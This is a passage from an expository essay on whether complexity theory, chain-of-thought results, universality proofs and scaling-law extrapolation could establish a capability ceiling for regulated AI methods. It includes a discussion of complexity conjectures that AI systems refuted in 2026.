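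The paper's main point is that a hybrid of recurrent memory and attention can get past all three obstacles, although its memory then has to grow with the text. The hybrid's advantage in training was less clear-cut than the theory might suggest. On a task combining recall with tracking, it succeeded in every run, but a purely recurrent model also succeeded in one. The researchers also predict that the industry will converge on hybrids, but they label this a conjecture. Their results identify limits of particular designs and show developers how to combine those designs to avoid them.

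### Do the limits matter at practical sizes?

TC0 circuits can add up a long list of large numbers or multiply them all together. In *AI and the Power of Nonuniform Circuits* (2025), a post on the blog Computational Complexity, Lance Fortnow points out that little has been proved to be beyond such circuits when their designer can choose a separate circuit for each input length. No one has even proved that they can't solve every problem in NEXP, a class that includes problems far too hard for any computer to solve in practice. Fortnow would be astonished if they could. But he also thinks that recent AI systems, whose weights resemble a circuit worked out in advance by a long training run, show that these circuits are far more powerful than theorists expected.

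Even for a task outside TC0, the theorem concerns all input lengths at once. It implies that a model with a given number of layers fails on some sufficiently long input, but it gives no length at which the failure begins. Merrill and Sabharwal (2025), in *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way*, worked out how many layers are enough to track swaps. The method resembles the pairing scheme for parity. The first round combines neighbouring swaps into single rearrangements, the next combines those in pairs, and a million swaps take 20 rounds. A transformer needs about four layers for each round and a few more to finish, for a total of

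4⌈log₂ n⌉ + 5

where the brackets mean rounding up. That is 85 layers for a million swaps. With 32 layers, a common number in small language models, the construction reaches 64 swaps. With the 80 layers of Llama 3.1 70B, it reaches about 262,000.

This shows that suitable weights exist, and the researchers also tested whether training finds them. They trained transformers with 6 to 24 layers on 100 million sequences of permutations and recorded the longest sequence each could track with at least 95% accuracy. Adding about five layers doubled that length, while doubling the width of a six-layer model added only about seven moves. If those trends continue, a model would need about 32 layers to track a thousand moves, whereas a six-layer model would need a width of around 2^145, which nobody could build.

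A limit on depth can therefore be severe, and extra width does almost nothing to overcome it. But depth is one of the easiest things for a developer to change, so this is the kind of removable limit that worried Yudkowsky. A rule that fixed the number of layers would also have to cover looped transformers, which pass data through the same block of layers repeatedly. The 2025 paper proves that a looped model can track swaps over inputs of any length, with the same weights, if the number of repetitions grows with the logarithm of the length.

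The number of layers can also understate how much computation a task takes. Merrill and Sabharwal show that a transformer with 18 + 2⌈log₂ n⌉ layers can decide whether a route connects two points in a network of n points. For 128 points that is only 32 layers, but their construction also adds n³ blank tokens, about two million, to the input as working space.

Some tasks, such as working out the output of an arbitrary circuit, probably don't allow a shortcut of this kind at all. Unless another widely held belief in complexity theory is wrong, no depth that grows only as a fixed power of the logarithm of the input length is enough for every case. If a task had a million steps that had to happen one after another, a model answering at once might need something like a million layers. Fixing the number of layers would put such tasks out of reach at practical sizes. People who had to answer at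 once would fail at them too, since nobody can follow even a thousand swaps in their head. People can normally use pencil and paper, though, so the restriction would hold a model below human ability only if it also stopped the model from writing things down.

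## Does a limit survive when the model is placed in a larger system?

The limits on fixed-depth networks apply to a model that answers in one pass, but developers rarely use a model that way. They run it in a loop, store its results, connect it to other programs and start many copies of it. The resulting system can do things that none of its parts can do alone.

### A small table that can compute anything

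A Turing machine, the model of a computer that Alan Turing described in 1936, has a tape of cells with a symbol in each, and a head that reads one cell at a time. A fixed table of rules determines what the head writes, which way it moves and which of a few internal states the machine enters next. In 2009, Neary and Woods published a Turing machine with 15 states and two symbols, so its table has 30 entries. In state J, for example, the machine stops if it reads a 1, but if it reads a 0, it writes a 1, moves one cell left and enters state K.

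By itself, this table can only look up one of 30 entries. Yet the machine is universal, meaning that it can carry out any computation that any computer can if its tape starts with the right symbols. The tape holds the program, and the table only has to execute it. The tape must also be able to grow, because with n cells there are at most 15·n·2^n combinations of state, head position and tape contents, so the machine must eventually stop or repeat itself.

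In *Autoregressive Large Language Models are Computationally Universal*, Schuurmans, Dai and Zanini (2024) adapted this machine so that a language model could run it. The memory is a line of symbols. At each step the system reads the first two, looks the pair up in a list of 2,027 rules, adds the result to the end of the line and deletes the first symbol. The researchers put the rules in a prompt for Gemini 1.5 Pro, a Google model, and checked that it gave the right output for every rule. No other case can come up, so if the model always gives the same output for the same input, the check covers computations of any length. All but 16 of the rules add one symbol, which keeps the line the same length, and the other 16 add two. Without those 16 the memory could not grow, and the system would not be universal.

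A 4-gram model, one of the simple counting models, can run any Turing machine in the same way. The Chinese room's library was impossibly large because it stored whole conversations. A table of four-symbol phrases can be small, and with a growing line of symbols to work on, the model can still compute anything a Turing machine can.

But it is very slow. When the line holds 1,000 symbols, moving the head one cell to the right takes almost a billion steps, or nearly four months at a hundred steps a second.

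### How much working is enough?

Language models have a faster loop, the chain of thought. The model writes a token of working, adds it to the input and runs again. Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) proved in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* that a transformer with a fixed number of layers can imitate any circuit of T simple gates by writing T tokens, one for the output of each gate. Attention fetches the two earlier values that the next gate needs, and the rest of the layer combines them. Each result, however deep in the circuit, becomes part of the input, so the model has its full depth available again for the next step.

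They also trained small transformers on tasks that seem to need many steps in sequence. One was the five-ball problem, which requires tracking rearrangements. Models that didn't write down their working mostly stayed at about 20% accuracy, the same as guessing one of five positions, while models that wrote down each intermediate arrangement did well. Another task was to square a number repeatedly, keeping only the remainder after division by a prime. A one-layer model could do this if it could write down each result.

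Written working helps mainly because the extra tokens carry intermediate results forward. Li and colleagues tested whether it might help just by giving the model more examples to learn from. They trained some models to predict the intermediate results without letting them use those results as input. This helped a little, but much less than real working did on the sequential tasks. An earlier experiment found that replacing the working with a row of dots was no better than answering directly.

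A very short chain adds almost no computational power. A chain of 20 binary digits has about a million possible versions, roughly as many as there are tokens in a million-token input. A circuit can try them all at once and keep the one in which each digit is what the model would have written. This takes about a million times as many gates but hardly any more depth, so the system is still in TC0.

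Merrill and Sabharwal (2023) worked out what longer chains of thought add in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*. Kolaitis and Sengupta bring together these results and later ones. The theorems use slightly different idealised transformers, but the overall pattern is clear.

| Tokens of working for an input of n tokens | What a transformer can solve |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC0 |
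| About log n | Still only problems in TC0 |
| About n | Tracking swaps over any length, but nothing that takes much more than n² time |
| Up to a fixed power of n | Exactly the problems that an ordinary computer can solve in time that grows as a fixed power of n |
| Unlimited | Anything a computer can compute |

Every row has the same number of layers, so a regulator who relied on the first row's limit would also have to restrict how much the model writes.

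### One model for every program

Li and colleagues' construction builds the circuit into the model, so a different task needs a different model. Qiu, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Ask, and it shall be given*, showed that a single fixed transformer is enough, because the prompt can specify the task as a program. The program consists of very simple instructions, such as writing a 1 on a tape or jumping to another instruction if the current cell holds a 0. The transformer records each action as a token and uses that record to work out what is on the tape. Its weights take only the values 0, ½, 1, 2 and 3. A program that runs for t steps needs at most about t·log t tokens.

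Suppose a law permits this transformer with any prompt and unlimited intermediate steps. If any computer program can do a task as well as a person, then some prompt makes the transformer do it equally well. Nobody could therefore prove that the permitted systems are capped below human level, unless no possible program can match human ability.

The universality proof settles much less about what such a model will do in practice. Qiu and colleagues assume exact arithmetic, an unlimited context window and a simplified form of attention that looks only at the best-matching tokens. The last assumption matters less now, since Kolaitis and Sengupta cite a 2026 proof that standard attention is also enough for universality. But someone still has to find the right prompt. A 1980s home computer would also be universal if its memory could grow without limit, but it could not do research without a suitable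 program.

The theorem also does not show that training would produce weights like these. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge this, and Kolaitis and Sengupta call connecting such results to the behaviour of trained models a central challenge. Any cap on prompted language models would have to come from what they learn or how reliably they carry it out.

### Errors over a long chain

A universal machine has to get every step right. Suppose a model gets each step right 99% of the time, its errors are independent and it never notices them. Its chance of completing 100 steps correctly is 0.99^100, or 37%. At 99.9% per step, the chance is 90%. Half of all runs fail within about 69 steps at 99% accuracy and within about 693 steps at 99.9%.

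A fixed error rate therefore does limit unchecked work, and quite sharply. But cutting the error rate tenfold makes the feasible chain ten times longer, so this limit moves whenever training improves. Developers can also move it without improving the model at all:

| Method, with a 1% error rate per step | 100 steps all correct | 1,000 steps all correct |
|---|---|---|
| No checking | 37% | 0.004% |
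| Majority vote of three attempts at each step | 97% | 74% |
| Perfect check of each step, with one retry | 99% | 90% |
| Ten attempts at the whole task, with a perfect check of the final answer | 99% | 0.04% |

Checking each step works best of these methods and also takes the least work. The model retries a step only when it fails, which adds about 1% more work, not counting the checks. Checking only the final answer works well for the short task but is almost useless for the long one, which would need about 23,000 attempts on average.

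Voting depends on the wrong answers differing from one another. If a model gets a particular step right only 40% of the time and its wrong answers all agree, a majority vote of five attempts is right 32% of the time, and adding more attempts lowers the accuracy further.

The classic demonstration with real models is *Large Language Monkeys*, by Bradley Brown and colleagues (2024), which gave a language model repeated attempts at fixing real software bugs and used the software's own tests to check the fixes. The model fixed 15.9% of the bugs with one attempt at each and 56% with 250. On tasks with no automatic check, where a vote or a trained scoring model chose the answer, more attempts stopped helping after several hundred.

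### Would banning reasoning models have worked?

The dead-end proposal's rule, which permits only plain language models without added search, can serve as a test. Its author counted OpenAI's GPT series as permitted and the o series as prohibited, and already thought it was late for such a rule.

In September 2024, OpenAI announced o1, the first of its o series, which it had trained with reinforcement learning to write a long chain of thought before answering. The model could use this chain of thought to try different approaches and correct its mistakes. OpenAI reported that on a 2024 mathematics competition for American high-school students, its plain model GPT-4o solved 12% of the problems and o1 solved 74%, with one attempt each. Taking the most common of 64 answers raised o1's score to 83%, and using a trained scoring model to choose among 1,000 answers raised it to 93%. In 2025, researchers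 disagreed about whether reasoning models' accuracy collapses on longer puzzles. In 2026, AI systems solved open problems in mathematics that people had worked on for decades.

A regulator in early 2024 who had measured plain models on such problems might have taken the low scores for a ceiling. The improvement did not require a new architecture. A reasoning model also produces one token at a time, and the theorems about fixed-depth networks apply to both kinds of model. The rule would have banned a very valuable way of training, but the permitted models would still have had the same theoretical power.

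Developers would also have had ways to recover much of the benefit. A plain model writes out intermediate steps if the user asks for them. A separate program can use it to generate many solutions, test them and send the failures back for correction. Developers can also add the solutions that pass to the training text for the next plain model. That training is still ordinary next-word prediction, so the rule would have to restrict the data as well.

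The proposal's author anticipated part of this, accepting that developers might be able to train almost any skill into a language model but thinking they might need a more powerful AI to produce the training data. Limiting that AI would then indirectly limit plain language models. This was a reasonable hope for tasks where only a better system can supply good examples. It fails where a program can check the answers, because the plain model can then produce its own examples and the program can discard the bad ones.

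### Limits that a loop does not remove

Checking removes only the errors that the checker catches. Let p be the chance that an attempt is correct and f the chance that the checker accepts a wrong one. If the system keeps trying until the checker accepts an answer, and the checker always accepts correct ones, the accepted answer is correct with probability

p / (p + (1 − p)·f)

This formula does not include the number of attempts, so more attempts do not change the share of accepted answers that are correct. If a model solves a hard problem 1% of the time and the checker lets through 5% of wrong answers, that share is only about 17%. This is a ceiling for that combination of model and checker, but it rises if the developer improves either one. With the same model and a checker that lets through 0.1% of wrong answers, it would be about 91%.

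For some tasks there is no good checker to improve. It may take years, for example, to learn whether a business strategy is sound. A capped method might stay capped at such tasks for a long time. That would reassure a regulator only if the dangerous tasks were also hard to check, and it is easy to check whether an attempt to break into a computer has succeeded.

Too little memory can also impose a limit that writing out intermediate steps does not remove. Steifer (2026), in *Provably Shorter Scratchpads in Hybrid DeltaNet-Attention Decoders*, considers a model that reads a list of n bits, then a position in the list, and must combine the bit at that position with the parity of the whole list. A recurrent layer can track the parity and an attention layer can fetch the bit, so a model with both kinds of layer answers in one pass. Under the paper's assumptions about numerical precision, a model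 with attention alone needs a number of intermediate steps that grows as a power of the input length.

A purely recurrent model does worse. If the list has n bits and the model's memory holds fewer than n − 1 bits, the model fails on some inputs no matter how much it writes. A list of a million bits therefore requires at least 999,999 bits of memory. By the time the position arrives, a model with less memory has already lost some of the list, and anything it then writes can draw only on what is left. The proof does not depend on any unproved assumption about circuits.

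But this limit depends on the model reading the list only once. If another program gives the model the list again after the question, the model only has to store the parity and the position and track its place in the list, which takes a few dozen bits. A system that can reread its input can therefore get around this limit, even though no amount of working removes it.

The most general surviving limit is on running time. Merrill and Sabharwal proved that a transformer that reads n tokens and writes t tokens of intermediate reasoning cannot solve a problem that takes an ordinary computer much more than t² + n² steps. The bound is quadratic because attention lets each new token draw on all the earlier ones. It holds for any weights, so no training can overcome it. Once the reasoning is longer than the input, doubling its length can at most roughly quadruple the computation used to reach the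 answer.

### What a rule about one component must cover

A restriction on written working also has to cover looped transformers, which take extra steps without producing text. Researchers call this a form of latent thought. *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* (2025) cites a proof that looped transformers can do any deterministic computation possible with written working, in the same number of rounds. The restriction would also have to count working across separate conversations, because otherwise a user could reach the limit, paste the unfinished working into a new prompt and continue.

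A limit on the model's own memory does little to constrain the larger system if the model can write to a file and read it back, or if another program shows it the relevant text again. The limit would have to apply to everything the system can store and consult.

Tools can make a limit on the length of a model's working almost irrelevant. A model that can't track a million swaps in one pass may still write a ten-line program that does. The program takes perhaps a hundred tokens, and an ordinary processor runs it in a fraction of a second. The theorem about running time still applies to the model, but the processor now does the computation.

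Extra copies allow more attempts and more votes, and if the copies read each other's output, they also form a loop. An inspector could not tell how long the combined chain was by examining any single copy.

A limit on the whole system's total computation, including its tools and every copy, would block all of these routes. But it would be enforced from outside the method, and it would become less effective over time, which is the problem the dead-end proposal was meant to avoid.

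## What is a proof of a ceiling worth if it rests on an unproved assumption?

Several of the limits described so far depend on an unproved belief about computation, such as the belief that no fixed-depth circuit of moderate size can track five balls. A proof that relies on such a belief is a conditional proof. It shows that if assumption A is true, then limit B holds, but it doesn't show whether A is true.

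Computer scientists write many proofs that rest on unproved assumptions because they have few ways of showing directly that a problem is hard. Lance Fortnow defended the practice in *The Moral Hazard of Avoiding Complexity Assumptions* (Computational Complexity, 2016). He conceded that some of the assumptions were too strong for complete confidence, but thought nobody was likely to disprove them soon. His forecast held until October 2026, when AI systems refuted three of the best-known assumptions.

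### Three assumptions that fell

The most famous of the three is about a puzzle called 3-SAT, which has n variables, each either true or false, and a list of clauses such as "x₁ is true, or x₅ is false, or x₇ is true". The task is to decide whether some setting of the variables satisfies every clause. Trying all the settings takes 2^n attempts, about a million billion for 50 variables.

In 1999, Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), the conjecture that for some constant c > 0, every algorithm for 3-SAT takes at least 2^(cn) steps, where n is the number of variables. The strong version, SETH, covers k-SAT, in which each clause has k parts. It is the conjecture that for every ε > 0, there is a k for which no algorithm solves k-SAT in 2^((1−ε)n) steps. Roughly, if SETH is true, no algorithm does much better than exhaustive search once the clauses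 are long enough.

OpenAI refuted both with an algorithm that Fortnow describes in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). For any fixed clause length, and leaving aside a smaller factor, it takes

2^(O(n·log log n / √(log n)))

steps, where the O allows for a constant multiplier. As n grows, √(log n) outgrows log log n, so the exponent eventually drops below cn for every c above zero. Anthropic's *A 2^(o(n)) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) gave another refutation within days, and both companies checked their results in Lean, a program that verifies every step of a proof. Nobody has to take either company's word for it now. According to Cook (2026), in *An elementary refutation of ETH*, Noam Mazor and Rafael Pass have since published a self-contained proof of 18 pages.

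The other two assumptions concerned everyday problems. 3SUM is the problem of deciding whether any three numbers in a list of n whole numbers add up to zero, and a clever method takes about n² steps. All-pairs shortest paths is the problem of finding the shortest route between every two points in a network of n points, and the textbook method takes about n³ steps. Researchers had conjectured that no algorithm could reduce either exponent at all. New algorithms reduce them to 1.9992 and 2.9995, as Williams (2026) describes in *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP via Triangles in Sparse Lopsided Graphs*. Bill Gasarch, who writes the blog Computational Complexity with Fortnow, credits the algorithms to Anthropic in *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026). His post includes a note he wrote two years earlier, which says that all three assumptions were widely believed and that he agreed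 with them.

None of this makes a computer noticeably faster. If the new 3SUM method had no overheads, it would save about 1% on a list of a million numbers, and it would take a list of about 10^376 numbers to save half. The 3-SAT algorithm is no more practical, since even if the hidden constant is 1, its exponent falls to half of n only at about 10^77 variables. Voss (2026), in *AI Models Independently Refute 27-Year-Old ETH Conjecture*, reports that Anthropic's version overtakes exhaustive search only above 10^10,000 variables. Programmers already solve large practical instances with conflict-driven clause learning, and Fortnow predicts in Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026) that no version of the new algorithm will ever beat it.

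### What happened to a limit on attention

One group of results about transformers relied on SETH. Standard attention compares every token with every other, so n tokens need about n² comparisons, or a trillion for a million tokens. Developers have long looked for a faster method.

*On the Computational Complexity of Self-Attention* (Keles, Wijewardena and Hegde, 2022) proves that if SETH is true, no algorithm can compute self-attention in much less than n² steps, even approximately. *Fast Attention Requires Bounded Entries* (Alman and Song, 2023) shows that a good approximation takes little more than n steps if the numbers that enter the attention calculation stay well below √(log n). Once they reach that size, SETH again implies nearly n² steps.

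Alman and Yu (2024), in *Fundamental Limitations on Subquadratic Alternatives to Transformers*, extended this to competing architectures. Their task is to find the most similar pair in a collection of n documents. A transformer can do it, but under the same kind of assumption no model that runs in well under n² time can, whatever its design or training. This is close to the form of a cap that a regulator could use, because it covers a whole class of methods and names a task that all of them fail. (It limits speed, though, so a developer who can pay for n² steps can still do the task.)

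SETH is false, so these results can no longer rely on it. They may still be true, because they can rest on a weaker assumption called the orthogonal-vectors conjecture. The problem is to decide whether, among n lists of zeros and ones, there are two that never have a 1 in the same position. The conjecture is that no algorithm solves this in n^(2−ε) steps for any ε > 0 when the lists are somewhat longer than log n.

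SETH supported the conjecture through a simple translation. A formula's 40 variables can be divided into two groups of 20, each with about a million possible settings. Each setting gets a list with one entry per clause: 0 if the setting satisfies the clause and 1 if it doesn't. A setting from the first group and one from the second together satisfy the whole formula exactly when their lists never both have a 1 in the same place. Comparing every pair takes 2^40 steps, the same as exhaustive search, so a faster way to find such a pair would also be a faster way to satisfy the formula.

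A fast algorithm for orthogonal vectors would give a fast one for k-SAT, but the translation does not work in reverse, so OpenAI's fast algorithm for k-SAT does not give one for orthogonal vectors. Williams lists the hypotheses that the new 3SUM and shortest-path methods refute. The orthogonal vectors conjecture is not among them, so it appears to stand, but with much less support. In 2018, Abboud, Bringmann, Dell and Nederlof had tied it to a second assumption, about finding groups of connected points in weighted networks, and Williams's results refute that assumption too, for ordinary networks. The remaining support is mainly that people have tried and failed to beat n², which was also true of 3SUM.

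All three attention results can be derived from the conjecture. Alman and Song's proof starts from a different problem, approximate nearest-neighbour search, but Chen and Williams had shown in 2019 that the two problems are equally hard in the relevant sense. Fortnow points out that the failure of ETH and SETH does not make their consequences false. SETH's failure doesn't require anyone to redesign a transformer and hasn't produced a faster exact attention algorithm, but we should now be less confident that no such algorithm exists.

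### Limits that AI systems proved

Some other limits from the same autumn need no assumption. The most surprising concerns matrix multiplication, which means multiplying tables of numbers and takes up most of a neural network's compute. The school method takes about n³ steps to multiply two n-by-n tables. According to Computational Complexity's *When is it plausible that a result is optimal?* (2026), the exponent fell to 2.807 in 1969 and 2.376 in 1990, but after another 36 years of work it had reached only 2.371.

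In October, OpenAI lowered the exponent to 2.25, a drop more than twenty times as large as all the progress since 1990. In November, it proved that 2.25 is the best possible. The size of the drop was unexpected because slow progress since 1990 had made the exponent look close to its minimum. The proof was also unexpected, because many specialists believed the minimum was below 2.25. In *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* (Aaronson, 2026), the complexity theorist Scott Aaronson recalls colleagues who were extremely confident that the exponent was 2, although there was no strong argument for it.

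The lower bound covers circuits that add, subtract, multiply and divide numbers. Gasarch explains in Computational Complexity's *Reflections on the lower bound on Matrix Mult* (2026) that any such circuit needs at least n^2.25/2 multiplications or divisions to multiply two n-by-n tables. For tables with a thousand rows and columns, that is about 2.8 million, compared with a billion multiplications for the school method. No matching result exists for Boolean circuits, which work on individual bits and can therefore use tricks that arithmetic circuits cannot.

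The Fourier transform, which splits a signal into its frequencies, has a similar history. Since the 1960s, the standard algorithm had taken about N·log N steps for N measurements. OpenAI beat it very slightly in October, then proved in November that the number of steps needed is about N·√(log N), with matching upper and lower bounds. That proof covers linear circuits, whose gates can only scale numbers and add them. The belief that N·log N steps were necessary had to be disproved before anyone could prove the true limit. The same October release overturned a related belief about multiplying whole numbers. Harvey (2026) writes in *On the recently proposed o(n log n) integer multiplication algorithm* that most of the release's other results were at least expected to be true, but the multiplication result was not.

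The third limit is the closest to the major open questions about computation. The permanent of a square table is a sum of products, one for each way of picking entries so that every row and every column contributes exactly one. A 20-by-20 table has about 2.4 × 10^18 of these products. The determinant is the same sum with half of the products subtracted instead of added, and that change allows a shortcut that takes a few thousand steps for a table of this size. Leslie Valiant conjectured in the 1970s that the permanent has no comparable shortcut.

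In Valiant's terms, VP contains the families of polynomials that reasonably small circuits of additions and multiplications can compute, and VNP is a larger class that includes the permanent. Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) reports that in November Anthropic proved the two classes different. The permanent of an n × n matrix needs circuits of size at least 2^(Ω((log n)^(4/3))), where the Ω allows for a constant factor in the exponent. This bound grows faster than any fixed power of n, though the best known method takes about 2^n operations. OpenAI released its own proof, with a slightly weaker bound, the same day.

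Fortnow explains that this does not carry over to ordinary computers because circuits restricted to algebra may be much weaker than circuits that work on bits, and the proof offers no technique for handling the stronger kind. Researchers could prove all three limits without assumptions because they had restricted what the machine may do, and a program on a real chip need not be restricted in the same way.

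For unrestricted Boolean circuits, the best lower bound for any explicitly described problem had been about 3.1n gates for an n-bit input, according to Grewal and Kumar's *Improved Circuit Lower Bounds and Quantum-Classical Separations*. The matrix multiplication paper also improves on that bound, with a theorem that implies that checking a list for repeated entries takes at least about n·(log n)^η gates, for some η above zero. Go Check Yourself's *GCY's audit of OpenAI's ω = 9/4 & element distinctness circuit bridge* (2026) re-ran OpenAI's Lean proof through two separate checkers and added a Lean proof of the step to Boolean circuits. Neither the paper nor the audit gives a value for η. The new bound is a real advance on decades of work, but it still shows only that the circuit must be slightly larger than its input.

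### Has anyone separated TC0 from NC1?

The theorem that fixed-depth transformers stay within TC0 does not assume that any particular problem is hard, but the further claim that they cannot track swaps among five balls assumes that TC0 and NC1 are different. NC1 is the class of problems that circuits of two-input gates can solve when their depth grows only as the logarithm of the input length. Tracking the balls is as hard as any problem in NC1, so if a fixed-depth circuit of moderate size could do it using vote-counting gates, TC0 would contain all of NC1.

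Nobody appears to have proved this as of early December 2026. *TC0 wires*, an entry in an online catalogue of open problems checked on 10 August, treats it as open, and the autumn's results do not settle it. The proof about the permanent concerns algebraic circuits, and the new bound for repeated entries concerns a problem that is in TC0, because a fixed-depth circuit can compare all the pairs at once.

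The catalogue entry also shows how weak the known bounds are. In 1997, Impagliazzo, Paturi and Saks proved that a vote-counting circuit of depth d needs about n^(1 + 2.41^(−d)) wires to compute the parity of n bits. For a million bits and a depth of 10, that is only 0.2% more than one wire per bit. Yet a modest-looking improvement would be enough to show that TC0 and NC1 are different. Chen and Tell proved in 2019 that they are different if some problem as hard as any in NC1 needs about n^(1 + c^(−d)) wires for every c above 1. With c = 1.1, the bound in the example would be about 200 wires per bit.

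In the 1990s, Alexander Razborov and Steven Rudich gave an influential explanation of why such proofs are so hard to find. To show that a class of circuits cannot compute some function, researchers usually look for a property that random functions almost always have but no function computed by those circuits has. The proof is "natural" if a program can test for the property reasonably quickly, given the function's full table of outputs.

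But this test would also break codes. Cryptographers build pseudorandom functions, which are completely determined by a short secret key but are supposed to be impossible to tell apart from random functions with any feasible amount of work. If circuits in the class can compute such a function, the test can tell it apart from random functions, because they have the property and it does not. So if the pseudorandom functions are secure, no natural proof can work against that class. Moni Naor and Omer Reingold designed pseudorandom functions that TC0 circuits can compute, so the barrier covers TC0.

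This rules out the two main techniques of the 1980s. Grewal and Kumar extended one of them to circuits whose vote-counting gates can count only up to a small limit, which is about as far into TC0 as anyone has taken it. For a million inputs and a depth of three, that limit is around ten.

The barrier is also conditional. Naor and Reingold's functions are secure only if problems such as factoring large numbers are hard, and Aaronson expects AI to find algorithms that break some of the cryptography now in use. An algorithm that broke these functions would remove this obstacle to separating TC0 from NC1.

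Researchers can also go around the barrier. The proofs about the permanent finish with diagonalisation, an old technique that constructs a hard problem by making it differ from what each small circuit computes. This picks out one special problem instead of a property that most functions share. *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (Aaronson, 2026) suggests that this is how the proofs avoid the barrier. Another technique, due to Ryan Williams, turns a faster algorithm for analysing a class of circuits into a proof that the class cannot compute certain functions. An algorithm that disproves one assumption could therefore help prove a different limit.

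A proof that TC0 equals NC1 would remove the theoretical reason to expect that no trained transformer will track swaps, though it would not immediately produce one that does.

### Which assumptions could a safety claim use?

Gasarch's old note contains a helpful way to rank these assumptions. It gives two main reasons for believing that P ≠ NP, the conjecture that for some puzzles, checking a solution is much easier than finding one. The first is that people have tried hard to solve 3-SAT quickly and failed. The second is that a fast enough algorithm for 3-SAT would also solve every other problem in NP. Gasarch found the second reason more convincing, and regretted that nothing like it supported 3SUM, shortest paths and ETH, the three conjectures that were later disproved.

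The assumption that TC0 and NC1 are different has some support of the better kind, since a fixed-depth circuit for the five-ball problem would solve everything in NC1. But NC1 is a far smaller class than NP, so TC0 = NC1 would be less surprising than P = NP. I am more confident in this assumption than in the orthogonal-vectors conjecture, and much less confident in it than in P ≠ NP.

A weaker assumption is safer, but it gives a weaker limit. The assumptions that failed were claims that nobody could improve on a known method even slightly, and a saving of 0.0008 in an exponent was enough to refute one of them. Gasarch suggests replacing the old 3SUM conjecture with one that no algorithm takes fewer than about n^1.5 steps. If the attention results assumed only that orthogonal vectors takes n^1.5 steps, they would guarantee a billion steps for a million tokens instead of a trillion.

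Expert confidence is harder to use. Aaronson put the chance that P ≠ NP at 97%, lowered it to 95% when ETH fell, and raised it to 96% after the proofs about the permanent. These small adjustments seem reasonable for an assumption with so much support. But specialists also disagree about how close a proof is. Aaronson now feels that a proof of P ≠ NP is not far off, whereas Fortnow, in Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), does not expect to see one in his lifetime. He points out that such a proof would have to show that every efficient algorithm, including every possible set of neural-network weights, fails on certain problems.

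If a regulator had approved a system because of a conditional proof and the assumption then failed, the system would be unchanged and would still fail the same tests. But the regulator would no longer have that reason to expect the next version to fail them too. How urgent that is depends on whether the refutation comes with a method that developers can use. The 3-SAT algorithm is useless in practice, so a regulator relying on ETH would probably have had time to respond. But the October algorithm for matrix multiplication shows that progress can also come in one large step after decades of tiny ones.

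The regulator might not hear about the failure promptly. Voss dates the central discovery in the ETH refutation to 16 October, ten days before the announcement, and Anthropic credits its own result to an internal research model. Both companies had every reason to publish, but a company that found a way past a legal cap would have a strong reason to keep it secret. Such a company might well be the first to find one, since AI systems made these discoveries. A cap that held everywhere would reduce that risk by removing the most capable systems, but the dead-end proposal still allows deep learning below its compute threshold.

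## Can small experiments show that a larger system will stop improving?

A regulator who does not want to rely on an unproved assumption could use measurements instead. Developers would train a series of small models with the permitted method, each with more compute than the last, and fit a scaling law to the results. If the fitted curve levelled off below human ability, the regulator would treat that level as the cap. Developers already forecast their largest training runs this way, but a cap would have to hold at every larger compute budget, not just for the next run.

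### Two curves for the same runs

Suppose the smallest experiment uses one unit of compute and the largest uses 1,000. Here are two possible curves for the loss at x units:

2·x^(−0.1)

0.453 + 1.547·x^(−0.15)

The first falls towards zero as compute grows, while the second has a floor at 0.453.

| Compute x | Loss without a floor | Loss with a floor |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| 30 | 1.42 | 1.38 |
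| 1,000 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 10,000 | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.50 | 0.65 |
| 1,000,000,000 | 0.25 | 0.52 |

Within the range of the experiments, the curves never differ by more than 3%, and lowering the 2 in the first formula to 1.97 halves the largest gap. At a billion units, though, the loss on the curve with the floor is twice the loss on the first curve. Refuting the floor directly would require a loss below 0.453, which the first curve reaches at about 2.8 million units, 2,800 times the size of the largest experiment.

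Very precise measurements could separate the curves sooner, but real measurements contain errors from imperfect tuning. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) trained transformers with 4 to 34 million parameters under many combinations of hyperparameters, the settings chosen before training, such as the learning rate. They could not get a reliable scaling law with 4 or 16 combinations at each size. With 64, the law was visible but predicted larger models poorly, and it was accurate only with 256. Small models were the hardest to tune. At 4 million parameters, 7.9% of random combinations came within 0.1 bits per character of the best loss, compared with 28.1% at 134 million.

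Even the well-tuned laws had been shown to hold only about one order of magnitude beyond the data. When the team fitted separate samples of runs, the curves agreed near the data but their estimated error floors varied greatly. Lourie and colleagues conclude that these estimates are unreliable until the curve begins to flatten. This is a problem for a regulator who needs to know the ceiling in advance, because developers would have to bring the method close to it before anyone could locate it. Checking a cap just below human ability, for example, would require building systems of nearly human ability.

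The same paper shows how much a prediction can depend on the assumed floor. It compares two transformer designs, one that applies layer normalisation before each block's main computation and one that applies it after. Normalising first scaled better over the sizes tested. If each design has its own floor, the fitted curves predict that normalising afterwards eventually overtakes it, but if the designs share a floor, they predict that this never happens. Anyone comparing a supposedly capped method with deep learning would have to choose between the same two assumptions, and small runs would do little to show which is right.

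### Curves that change shape

An extrapolation also assumes that the curve keeps its shape. *Broken Neural Scaling Laws* (Caballero et al., 2022) proposes a formula for curves that change shape. On logarithmic axes, a scaling law with no floor is a straight line, while this formula can produce a series of straight segments joined by smooth bends. It can describe arithmetic, where a sharp change comes late, and cases where results get worse before they improve. Caballero and colleagues report considerably more accurate extrapolations than with earlier formulas. However, each bend adds three numbers to fit: its position, its sharpness and the change in slope. A sharp bend far beyond the largest run barely affects the results of smaller runs, so no formula can detect it from them.

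For a time, performance on some tasks seemed to fall, not just level off, as language models got larger. *Inverse Scaling* (McKenzie et al., 2023) describes 11 datasets of such tasks, collected through a public contest called the Inverse Scaling Prize, and suggests four causes: models tended to repeat memorised text instead of following the prompt, imitated undesirable patterns in their training data, followed misleading examples, or did an easy task instead of the harder one they were given.

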